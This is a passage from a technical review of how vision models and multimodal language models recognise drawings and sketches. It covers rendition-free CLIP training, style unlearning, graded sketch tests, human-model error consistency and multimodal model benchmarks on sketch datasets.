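They first had to separate natural images from renditions, which they did mainly by texture, using a labelling handbook. A photograph with a watermark or a fake background counts as natural, and so does a grainy or blurry one if its fine texture survives. A picture with flat or simplified texture is a rendition. Pictures that mix the two, or that consist mainly of text, are ambiguous.

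The sorting worked like this:

1. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous, checking and correcting the suggestions of a rough classifier.
2. They used 13,000 of these to train several domain classifiers, which are programs that recognise the type of picture rather than the object. They kept 3,000 images to choose between the programs and 3,000 for a final test.
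3. They chose one program to find natural images and another to find renditions. They made each so strict that 98% of the images it selected from the validation set were of the right type.
4. They ran both programs on all 200 million images and left out any that neither program selected with confidence.

This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. Almost 64% of the collection was in neither. The strict settings missed about 59% of the natural images and 65% of the renditions in validation, but a smaller, clean set was more useful here than a larger, mixed one.

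The table shows the share of renditions that the programs found in each training set at the strict setting and at the normal one.

| Training set | Images | Renditions, strict | Renditions, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 200 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M without lookalikes | 187 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |

Even by the strict count, the 2023 pruning left about 12 million renditions, roughly three quarters of the original number. This could explain why CLIP's scores hardly fell.

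The real share of renditions in LAION-200M could be higher still. The annotator labelled 4,978 of the 19,000 images (26%) as renditions. The paper describes these images as random. If they are a fair sample, even the normal setting misses almost half of the renditions.

Two more annotators labelled the 3,000 images in the final test, and the majority label matched the original one 93% of the time. The original annotator probably had one of the three votes, which would make agreement more likely. All three annotators co-wrote the study. Still, the labels only needed to be reliable for clear cases, because the strict settings discard most of the unclear ones.

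### Training CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size. One set contained only images from LAION-Natural. In two others, renditions replaced some of the natural images, 13 million in one and 16 million in the other. A fourth set contained random images from LAION-200M.

The next table shows average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet domains. The last two columns give accuracy on the cleaned versions of the same tests.

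| Training images (about 57 million) | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Including 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Including 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing nearly a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests and lowered accuracy on the cleaned photographs by less than one percentage point. Both training sets had the same number of images, so the difference must come from their content.

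Training on random web images gave almost as good results on renditions as training on the mixture with 13 million renditions, although the random set had only 4.5 to 8 million by the programs' estimates. The first few million renditions may help more than later ones. The random set also had many ambiguous images, such as collages of photographs and drawings, which could help a model connect the two.

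The researchers repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million training images. At each size, they divided the accuracy of the model trained on natural images by that of a model trained on random web images. On the cleaned tests, the ratio was around 1 or higher for photographs but about 0.4 for most kinds of rendition. The ratio hardly changed with the size of the training set, so adding more photographs did not close the gap.

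The effective robustness results help explain what Fang and colleagues found. On unusual or difficult photographs, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural model had far less and was much closer to networks trained on ImageNet. Varied web photographs thus seem to make CLIP robust to new kinds of photograph, while most of its advantage on drawings comes from the drawings in its training data.

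ImageNet's own few drawings don't seem to have the same effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a domain classifier to select about a million natural images from ImageNet and trained ResNet-50 networks on them. These networks did about as well on renditions as networks trained on random ImageNet samples of the same size. ResNet-50's 36% score on ImageNet-R therefore mostly reflects transfer from photographs, apart from the few photographs in the test.

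### How many drawings a model needs

With separate collections of natural images and renditions, the researchers could also look for the best mixture. They kept the total number of images fixed, varied the proportions, and plotted accuracy on photographs against accuracy on renditions. If these are $a_N$ and $a_R$, the best mixture is the one farthest from zero on the plot, with the highest value of

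$$\sqrt{a_N^2+a_R^2}$$

The paper is inconsistent about the best ratio of renditions to natural images. The text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, but the plot's caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so only 1:1 fits both.

The results for the mixtures of 57 million images are inconclusive. By this formula, the mixture with 16 million renditions scores slightly higher than the one with 13 million (57.1 against 56.4), but both have fewer than one rendition for every two natural images. Testing a mixture of that size with equal numbers of renditions and natural images would have required more than 28 million renditions, and the researchers had only 16 million.

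The formula also gives the best mixture only if photographs and renditions matter equally. A developer who wanted to classify holiday photographs would need far fewer drawings than that mixture contains.

A second experiment added increasing numbers of renditions to a fixed number of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. Models therefore learn something from photographs that helps them recognize drawings, even if they can't make full use of it until they have seen some drawings. This fits the TU-Berlin result with the features AlexNet learned from photographs.

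However, a few renditions raised accuracy on drawings more than a much larger number of extra natural images did. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, but this benefit soon levelled off.

### How far the result extends

The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues are good evidence that CLIP's high scores on renditions depend on having seen many of them in training. But the model trained on natural images still averaged 17.8% on the cleaned renditions, where random guessing would average about 0.3%. Their conclusion that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unfamiliar domains is therefore too strong if it means that CLIP learns nothing from photographs that transfers to drawings.

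All of these experiments used one fairly small model, a vision transformer that cuts images into 32-pixel patches, and at most 57 million images. The researchers expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the ratio was so stable between 4 and 57 million images, a fourteenfold range. OpenAI's original dataset of 400 million images is only another seven times larger. The result is less certain to hold for larger models. Larger ResNets did better on ImageNet-R with the same photographs, so a larger CLIP model might also do better when trained only on natural images.

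The definition of a rendition could affect the result in either direction. LAION-Natural can include realistic computer graphics, and perhaps some finely textured paintings, because the handbook defines renditions by texture rather than by how someone made the picture. Some of the 17.8% might therefore come from artificial images. On the other hand, the cleaned tests may be especially hard for a model that has seen no renditions. The model trained on natural images reached 54% of the accuracy of the model trained on random web images on the original tests, and 45% on the cleaned ones.

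Sorting images by style can also change which objects they show. Most pictures of a triceratops are drawings or models, so a collection without renditions may have few examples of the animal. A model trained on it could fail on a cartoon triceratops because it never learned the word, even if it could handle the cartoon style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this. Average accuracy on photographs hardly changed between the training sets, so the models probably had enough examples of most ordinary objects, but large losses on a few classes could have little effect on the average.

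A better test would match the captions as well as the number of images. For every drawing of a teapot in one training set, the other would have a photograph of a teapot. Any remaining difference in performance on drawings would then be much harder to attribute to objects missing from one training set.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because one concerns near-duplicates of the test images and the other concerns style. CLIP can recognise a test sketch without having been trained on it or anything very similar, but it does much better if its training data include millions of other drawings.

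### Making CLIP forget a style

Training the 28 or so small CLIP models in the 2024 study from scratch took about 8,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs less computing, called unlearning, which further trains a finished model to make it lose certain knowledge.

They chose DomainNet as the data for the model to forget. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the model's internal features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, and trained the model to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they trained the model on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. They trained a control model only on the captioned images.

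| Test | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet paintings | 54.4% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| DomainNet doodles | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7% | 56.8% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |

Son and colleagues take these results as evidence that the unlearning worked. It did damage performance on DomainNet, and accuracy on doodles fell to chance. But compared with the control, accuracy fell more on DomainNet's photographs than on its paintings, so the model didn't just forget artistic styles. Accuracy also fell by almost 12 points on DomainNet's sketches but by less than a point on ImageNet-Sketch. A model that had forgotten what sketches look like should have done much worse on both. The unlearned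 model is therefore a poor substitute for one that never saw a drawing.

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 48.8% to 69.8% but left its accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R almost unchanged, at 52.6% compared with 52.7% before. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose four points. MIRO, a method meant to preserve what a model learned in pretraining, reached 74.1% on ImageNet but only 33.2% on ImageNet-R. A model can therefore get much better at naming objects in photographs while getting worse at naming the same kinds of object in art.

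Son and colleagues also tested fine-tuned CLIP models on 33 datasets that differed from ImageNet to varying degrees. Accuracy was lower on less familiar datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and a combined measure of how unusual the images and class names were. The correlation was −0.61 for the names alone and only −0.10 for the images alone. The pattern therefore seems to have more to do with new classes than with unusual images, so it is weak evidence about artistic style.

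Their own fine-tuning method did better on renditions, scoring 62.2% on ImageNet-R and 42.2% on ImageNet-Sketch after unlearning. It gives CLIP a second output that learns to recognise an image's style, and trains the output used for naming objects to be independent of it. The researchers used a text-to-image model to make the style examples, which were 4,096 pictures in 512 styles, such as pixel art, made without asking for any particular object.

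These pictures had no class labels, so they couldn't directly teach the model that a cartoon turtle is called a turtle, but they made artistic styles familiar to it again after the unlearning.

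## How recognition changes as a drawing loses detail

The comparisons of CLIP models trained with and without renditions used averages over images ranging from finished illustrations to 20-second doodles. Such averages can hide a model's failure on the sparsest drawings.

A graded test shows objects at several levels of detail, so researchers can measure how fast accuracy falls as detail disappears. If people take the same test, researchers can also check whether people and models fail on the same images.

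### Photographs, drawings and sketches of 42 objects

*From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) used three pictures of each of 42 objects, half natural and half man-made. The first was a photograph of the object with the background removed. A professional artist then made a line drawing, with contours very similar to those in the photograph, and a sparser sketch that distorted some contours and proportions. The sketches therefore tested whether recognition could tolerate distortion as well as missing detail.

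In an online experiment, 480 people named the pictures, and each person saw only one kind. The researchers gave the same pictures to three versions of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet and partly retrained on ImageNet-Sketch | 86% | 79% | 21% |

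People's recognition accuracy fell by seven points between photographs and sketches, while the ordinary VGG-16's fell by 77. But the network lost 65 of those points between photographs and drawings, a step that removed colour and texture and kept the contours. Training on restyled photographs recovered over half of that 65-point loss, and retraining on drawings recovered all of it.

Neither method improved recognition of the sketches much, and neither improvement was statistically significant. There were 42 pictures of each kind, so 2% is one sketch and 21% is nine. A network can evidently learn to handle the change from photographs to drawings and still fail when a drawing becomes sparse and distorted.

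Singer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The network may have been retrained on too few sparse drawings, since ImageNet-Sketch contains mostly detailed ones. Or recognising sparse sketches may require processing overall shape, for example by grouping separate lines, in a way that standard convolutional networks can't. Retraining the same layers on free-hand sketches would help decide between them. Brain recordings give some evidence against the second explanation, at least for people. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* reports that information about an object's category emerges about as fast for abstract drawings as for colour photographs, and concludes that people need no additional mechanism to recognise such drawings.

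### Where drawings and photographs part ways in the network

To find out where the ordinary VGG-16 went wrong, the researchers compared its internal responses layer by layer. If $a_i$ is the list of a layer's responses to object $i$, the dissimilarity of objects $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij}=1-r(a_i,a_j)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two lists. The 42 objects form 861 pairs, so each layer has 861 dissimilarities for photographs and another 861 for drawings. The researchers then correlated the two sets. A high correlation means that objects whose photographs produce similar responses also tend to have drawings that produce similar responses.

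The correlation between photographs and drawings increased up to the fourth of the network's five pooling layers, which summarise responses over small areas, and then fell sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches followed the same pattern but was lower, and it approached zero near the output. Drawings and sketches stayed similar throughout.

Similarity also rose in the middle layers of an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, so high similarity there doesn't prove that the trained network had learned anything abstract. In the later layers, similarity stayed high in the untrained network but collapsed in the trained one. Training on photographs slightly improved the match in some early layers and worsened it in the late ones.

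The late layers still held some information about the drawings, since a simple classifier trained on their responses to drawings could separate natural from man-made objects at better than chance. But a classifier that had learned this distinction from photographs failed on drawings in every layer. Both results could occur if the network shifts all its responses to drawings in the same direction. Such a shift would largely preserve the differences between drawings but put drawings on the wrong side of a boundary learned from photographs.

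This also explains why retraining worked so well on drawings. Singer and colleagues retrained only the layers after the fourth pooling layer, using about 51,000 images. The earlier features, learned from photographs, were good enough for drawings once the later layers were retrained.

### Sketches made in 4 to 32 seconds

A larger test varies the amount of detail by limiting drawing time. For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) asked 5,563 people to draw objects from 128 categories, such as lions, banjos and cars. Each person saw a photograph labelled with the object's name and had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw something others would recognise. They produced 89,797 sketches, and those made under shorter time limits had fewer strokes.

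Another experiment collected labels for 8,192 of the sketches from 1,709 people. They could choose from 1,854 object names and enter up to five guesses per sketch. The researchers pooled all the answers for each category and time limit. They measured how widely the answers spread with Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{\ell}p_\ell\log p_\ell$$

where $p_\ell$ is the share of answers that give label $\ell$. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer and rises as people disagree. A third measure, semantic neighbour preference, is about 0.5 if answers are spread evenly over all labels and approaches 1 if they favour labels close in meaning to the right one.

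| Time limit | Share of answers that were correct | Entropy | Semantic neighbour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

Each doubling of the time added five or six points, with no sign of levelling off at 32 seconds. The scores are much lower than the 90% for Singer and colleagues' sketches, but the scoring is much harsher. Someone who gives the right name and four other guesses contributes one correct answer out of five. The list of names was also very long, and most of the people drawing used a mouse or trackpad.

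A person with 32 seconds can draw more lines than a person with four, and can also draw each line more carefully. No four-second sketch was made by removing lines from a longer one, so the results show the combined effect of less detail and more haste.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 17 models, including ResNet-50, vision transformers and CLIP. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on its features using labelled sketches, so the study did not test transfer from photographs. The classifiers had learned only the 128 categories in the collection, while people chose among 1,854 names, so the accuracy of models and people cannot be compared. Like people, the models generally recognised more of the detailed sketches than of the sparse ones, and their answers varied more for the sparse ones.

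The researchers then checked whether models and people did well on the same groups of sketches, such as lions drawn in four seconds. Models and people agreed somewhat on all three measures, and CLIP was among the most accurate and most human-like models. But even the best models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

An advantage of fixed time limits is that the test images aren't chosen based on whether people or machines fail to recognize them. The 2020 paper *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who were correct fell by 0.71 on average, while the machines' score fell by only 0.14. When researchers in a later study chose the crops based on a machine's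 failures instead, the network's score fell more than people's did. A sudden drop in recognition can therefore result from how researchers chose the images.

### Error consistency

The comparison in SEVA pools 16 sketches at a time, so it can't show whether a person and a model fail on the same individual image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency, a use of a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If two observers have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of images:

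$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which they actually agree in this sense, error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the observers succeed and fail on the same images. Two observers who are each 80% accurate would agree on $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of images by chance. If they agree on 76%, then $\kappa=(0.76-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.25$. Out of 100 images, both would be wrong on eight, instead of the four expected by chance.

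The measure does not distinguish between wrong answers. If a person calls a sketched wolf a dog and a network calls it a safety pin, the two still count as agreeing.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied it to the edge maps and silhouettes from the 2018 texture study, in which ten people and a range of networks chose among 16 categories. The human scores in this table are averages across the ten people.

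| | Edge images | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 75% |
| AlexNet | 29% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 54% |
| DenseNet-201 (best network on edges) | 38% | 51% |
| ResNet-152 (best network on silhouettes) | 21% | 56% |

People did better on the edge images, presumably because these keep internal lines that a silhouette loses, but every network did better on the silhouettes. A single average over both sets would hide this reversal. The networks' weakness on edge images fits VGG-19's trouble with outlines in Baker and colleagues' experiments.

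On edge images, the networks' error consistency with people was close to zero, although pairs of networks reached values as high as 0.79. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks very likely use different strategies. The edge images are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because two observers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ can agree on at most $1-|p_i-p_j|$ of the images. For a person at 87% and ResNet-50 at 14%, the maximum is 27%, and chance alone predicts about 23%. Their error consistency therefore couldn't exceed about 0.05, however similar their strategies. On silhouettes, where the accuracies were closer, the limit would be about 0.56. Ordinary photographs are a fairer test, since people and networks were about equally accurate on them. On these photographs, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed less with people, although only two people took part.

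### Models that come closer to people

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image. They reused the earlier human results for edges and silhouettes, and added results from seven people who each judged 800 images from ImageNet-Sketch.

The best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets, including photographs with noise or low contrast. People remained more robust on sketches, edge images, silhouettes, blurred images and cue-conflict images. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Longer viewing removed most errors in Biederman and Blickle's test with deleted lines, so people's lead on these images might grow if they had more time.

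On sketches, most models made errors that were very similar to one another's but different from people's. The exceptions, which made more human-like errors, included CLIP and the two SWSL networks, which were trained on about 940 million images. Training data seemed to matter more than network design. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.74 on sketches, while two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on restyled ones, had only 0.44.

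Geirhos and colleagues found that on the five sets where people did better, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, since the maximum possible error consistency rises as a model's accuracy approaches the human level. Familiarity with drawings may also raise error consistency. CLIP's training data contained many drawings, so its human-like errors on sketches don't show that it would make similar errors in an unfamiliar style.

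High accuracy doesn't guarantee human-like errors. Across all 17 sets, the Noisy Student model had the highest accuracy, 83%, but its error consistency with people was only 0.17, compared with 0.28 for CLIP, which had 71% accuracy.

Newer studies have found more cases where accuracy and similarity to people do not go together. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models on strongly distorted images and found that the best ones matched or beat people, with error consistency ranging from 0 to 0.4. It argues that a better score on such images may now mean a less human-like model. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on silhouettes and scores their accuracy separately from their agreement with a panel of ten people.

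Objects drawn as fragmented contours seem to be much harder for models to recognize than distorted photographs. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist et al., 2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects with different amounts of their contours visible. People were accurate even when little of the contour was visible. Most models barely beat chance, and they improved less than people did as more of the contour was shown. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

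People recognized objects better from short lines that followed the contour than from fragments with no direction. Models that showed the same benefit from lines were more accurate, and the benefit grew with the size of the training set. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of data may teach models to join up contours. Large training sets usually also contain many drawings, so size may not be the only cause. But dotted and broken outlines are probably rare even on the web, so familiarity with the style is a less likely explanation here than for ordinary sketches.

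### When a sketch has no single right answer

A four-second sketch of a lion may show only a round head, a body and four legs. If most people call it a cat, a model that also answers "cat" is still marked wrong. As with TU-Berlin's pandas, the label records what the person meant to draw, even if the sketch has too little detail to identify it.

The SEVA results suggest that this is common. People gave the intended name in only 3.1% of their answers to four-second sketches, but their answers still leaned towards related objects, with a semantic neighbour preference of 0.63. Counting every other answer as equally wrong would miss most of what people got from the sketches.

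An alternative is to compare the full spread of answers. If $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions of labels and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance between them is

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,M)}$$

The divergence between two distributions of labels is 0 if they are identical and largest if they have no labels in common. Mukherjee and colleagues used it to compare people's sketches with those of CLIPasso, a program that adjusts a fixed number of pen strokes until CLIP's features for the drawing resemble its features for a photograph. Viewers gave similar labels to CLIPasso's 32-stroke drawings and people's 32-second sketches. The labels diverged more when CLIPasso used only four strokes, even though the two kinds of sketch were about equally recognisable at each level of detail. CLIPasso and people therefore seem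 to preserve different things when they can draw very little.

Human answers also become a less stable standard as images get harder. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people shared far fewer misclassifications on heavily distorted images than on mildly distorted ones. If people make different mistakes from one another, a model can hardly be expected to match them. The 2021 benchmark partly avoids this problem by excluding distortion levels where people averaged below 20% accuracy.

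Ambiguity can also make error consistency look too high. Imagine 100 sketches, ten of which are so unclear or badly labelled that everyone gets them wrong. Two observers each recognise 90% of the rest, and their errors on those are unrelated. Both have an accuracy of 81%, they agree on 83.8% of the sketches, and chance predicts 69.2%, so their error consistency is 0.47. Their strategies would seem similar, even though they agree more than chance predicts only because of the ten sketches that everyone gets wrong. ImageNet-Sketch contains wrong labels, which could explain some of the agreement between people and CLIP. However, many labelling mistakes don't matter when the images are sorted into only 16 broad categories.

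Matching pictures instead of naming them avoids some of these problems, such as deciding what a cartoon giraffe should be called. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* uses 24 items, each shown as a photograph, a realistic contour drawing and a cartoon made only of line segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. For each photograph, the test ranks the 24 cartoons by how closely a network's responses to them match its response to the photograph. With so few cartoons to choose from, though, a network may be able to match the giraffe by its long neck alone.

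## What multimodal language models make of drawings

Unlike an ordinary classifier or CLIP, a multimodal language model answers in words instead of scoring a list of classes. It may answer "a cartoon of some kind of wading bird", and the evaluator has to decide which class that means. It can also answer questions that a classifier can't, such as where the bird's beak is. But many of these questions tell the model what the drawing shows, so it may be able to answer them without using the drawing.

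### Turning a written answer into a class

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of asking a model to classify a photograph:

- The prompt lists all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the model has to copy out one of them.
- The prompt offers four classes, one of which is correct.
- The model names the object in its own words, and a text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers, finds the class name closest in meaning.

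Models that receive the full list sometimes give an answer that isn't on it. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of photographs and GPT-4o for 5.3%. Some earlier studies marked such answers wrong. Kisel and colleagues also tried matching them to the nearest class, so that "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet class, might count as "albatross". The table shows accuracy on 31,250 photographs with ImageNet's original labels.

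| Model | Full list | Full list, stray answers matched | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL look equally good when given the full list, but Qwen3-VL leads by more than nine points when the models answer in their own words. LLaVA-OneVision scores almost 19 points higher in its own words than with the list.

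Multiple choice gives much higher scores than choosing from the full list of classes. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o was right 74.7% of the time with the full list, 90.7% when the three wrong options were classes that another network often confuses with the right one, and 99.6% when they were random classes. A shorter list also makes ImageNet-R easier for ordinary classifiers.

Grouping images in a single request can also change a model's measured accuracy. Evaluators often do this to save money. When Kisel and colleagues put ten photographs of the same class in each request, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because models tend to give the whole group one label. An evaluator who sent a dataset's images in class order could therefore unintentionally raise the score by about ten points.

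Correcting ImageNet's labels raised GPT-4o's best score from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on the original labels, stayed at about 90%. The gap shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Kisel and colleagues conclude that wrong labels cause much of the apparent weakness of language models. But some of the change comes from their scoring rule, which counts every answer as correct on the 4.3% of photographs that show no ImageNet class. This rule most helps models that disagreed with the original labels.

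All these tests used photographs. Tests with drawings involve the same choices, and the wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch could also put language models at a disadvantage.

### Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested seven multimodal language models on both rendition sets. They gave each model the list of possible classes and several images at a time, and used whichever prompt had worked best on a small validation set. They included two specialist vision models for comparison, OpenCLIP H (an open version of CLIP) and Model Soups (a large vision transformer).

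| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups | 90.9% | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 66.3% | 51.2% |
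| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o was about as accurate on photographs as the ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained, but three times as accurate on sketches (67.3% against 22.4%). It was less accurate than OpenCLIP H by 7 percentage points on photographs, 9 on ImageNet-R and 6 on sketches, so it seems to have no special difficulty with sketches compared with that model.

Llama 3.2 scored only two points lower on sketches than on photographs, the smallest drop in the table, but mainly because its score on photographs was already so low. The score for o4-mini may be too low, since it did better when it received fewer images at once.

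The developers of most of these models don't publish their training data. To check whether the models had trained on the test images, Ramachandran and colleagues tried them on images posted online after the models' release. The models still did well, so the researchers found no evidence that copies of the test images in the training data had distorted the results. This check can't rule out domain contamination, in which models train on other images of the same kind as the test images.

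The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Training a language model to use sketches

O3SLM, the sketch-trained model by Gupta and colleagues, has to connect a sketch with a photograph as well as recognise what the sketch shows.

The researchers started with LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model. To make training sketches, their program cuts an object out of a photograph, converts it into a line drawing with a neural network, and adds detected edges. The first stage of training used 600,000 examples, each with a photograph, a sketch, and text that names, describes and locates the sketched object. The second stage used 215,000 examples of four tasks: locating objects, counting them, answering questions, and judging whether a photograph matches a sketch.

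In the counting test with COCO photographs, the smaller version of O3SLM gave the right number 31.3% of the time, compared with 16.4% for GPT-4o and 12.1% for LLaVA-1.5. On a second set of photographs, O3SLM's average was again higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o did better with sketches from Quick, Draw! (45.9% against 33.0%). The COCO result is better evidence of whether a model understands the sketch, because COCO photographs contain about three kinds of object each. Most photographs in the second set show only one kind, so a model could often count correctly without understanding the sketch.

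General models had no training on these unusual tasks, which could explain part of O3SLM's lead. In the locating test, when the query was a written name, the larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 13.4% and the larger O3SLM 21.0%, so the training had improved locating even without sketches. When the query was a sketch from the Sketchy database, LLaVA-1.5 fell to 4.2% while O3SLM scored 21.3%. The two tests may not cover the same objects, but the contrast suggests that O3SLM learned to use a sketch in place of a word.

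In the retrieval test, each model ranked 100 photographs by how well they matched a sketch. The smaller version of O3SLM ranked a photograph of the right class first for 65% of sketches, compared with 11% for LLaVA-1.5 and 5% for random guessing. O3SLM sometimes confused objects with similar structures. Gupta and colleagues give examples of question answering but no score for it.

### Asking about the parts of a sketch

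A model could name a zebra correctly without detecting whether the artist drew its ears. To test for this, *SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduced CommonSketch, a dataset of 23,100 sketches of 300 kinds of object. Twelve volunteers without art training drew the sketches, taking 60 to 80 seconds for each. GPT-4o generated a list of the elements that people usually draw for each object, such as a zebra's stripes and nostrils. People then removed unsuitable elements from the lists and marked which of the rest each sketch contained.

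Nine models then answered whether each element was present. The table gives results for five of them and for a program that always outputs "yes". The annotators gave only yes-or-no labels, so doubtful cases have no separate category.

The last column and the bottom row follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Park and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy | Present elements found | Absent elements reported as present |
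|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 83% | 11% |
| Molmo | 81.2% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.2% | 78% | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.6% | 82% | 50% |
| SmolVLM | 52.6% | 35% | 15% |
| Always "yes" | 64% | 100% | 100% |

Molmo found nearly everything in the sketches, but it also reported almost half of the missing elements as present. Answering yes every time would give an F-measure of about 0.78, and five of the nine models did no better.

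The sketches may also suit GPT-4o. It wrote a caption for each one, and volunteers had to redraw the object if the caption lacked the correct class name. As with the recognised drawings in Quick, Draw!, this removes sketches that one model fails to recognise.

Park and colleagues also propose a score for the sketches themselves, called SEA, which rewards a drawing for being recognisable with few elements. Let $P$ be the probability that a classifier such as CLIP gives the correct class, and $v$ the share of the object's usual elements that a language model finds in the sketch. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

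$$\text{SEA}=\tanh(2.2Z)$$

$$Z=P^{1.7}\ln\frac{1}{v}\,\tanh\!\left(4\ln\frac{P}{v}\right)-v^{0.8}(1-P)^{2.3}-0.4(1-P)^{1.7}$$

The first term rewards sketches that use fewer elements, and the other two penalise sketches that the classifier doesn't recognise. If $P$ is 0.9, a sketch with 30% of the usual elements scores about 0.97, while one with 80% scores about 0.15.

On six classes from SEVA, the average SEA score rose from −0.56 for four-second sketches to 0.43 for 32-second sketches, even though the latter had twice as many elements, which lowers the score. The classifier's average confidence rose from 0.17 to 0.75, more than offsetting the effect of the extra elements. SEA therefore mostly reflected how well the classifier recognised these sketches.

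In a test, 27 people agreed with SEA's ranking of three sketches about 88% of the time. But they saw the sketches already arranged in that order, which may have encouraged them to agree. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SEA depends on the models behind it, and that CommonSketch contains only sketches of single objects and has limited cultural coverage.

### Putting an object's parts in drawing order

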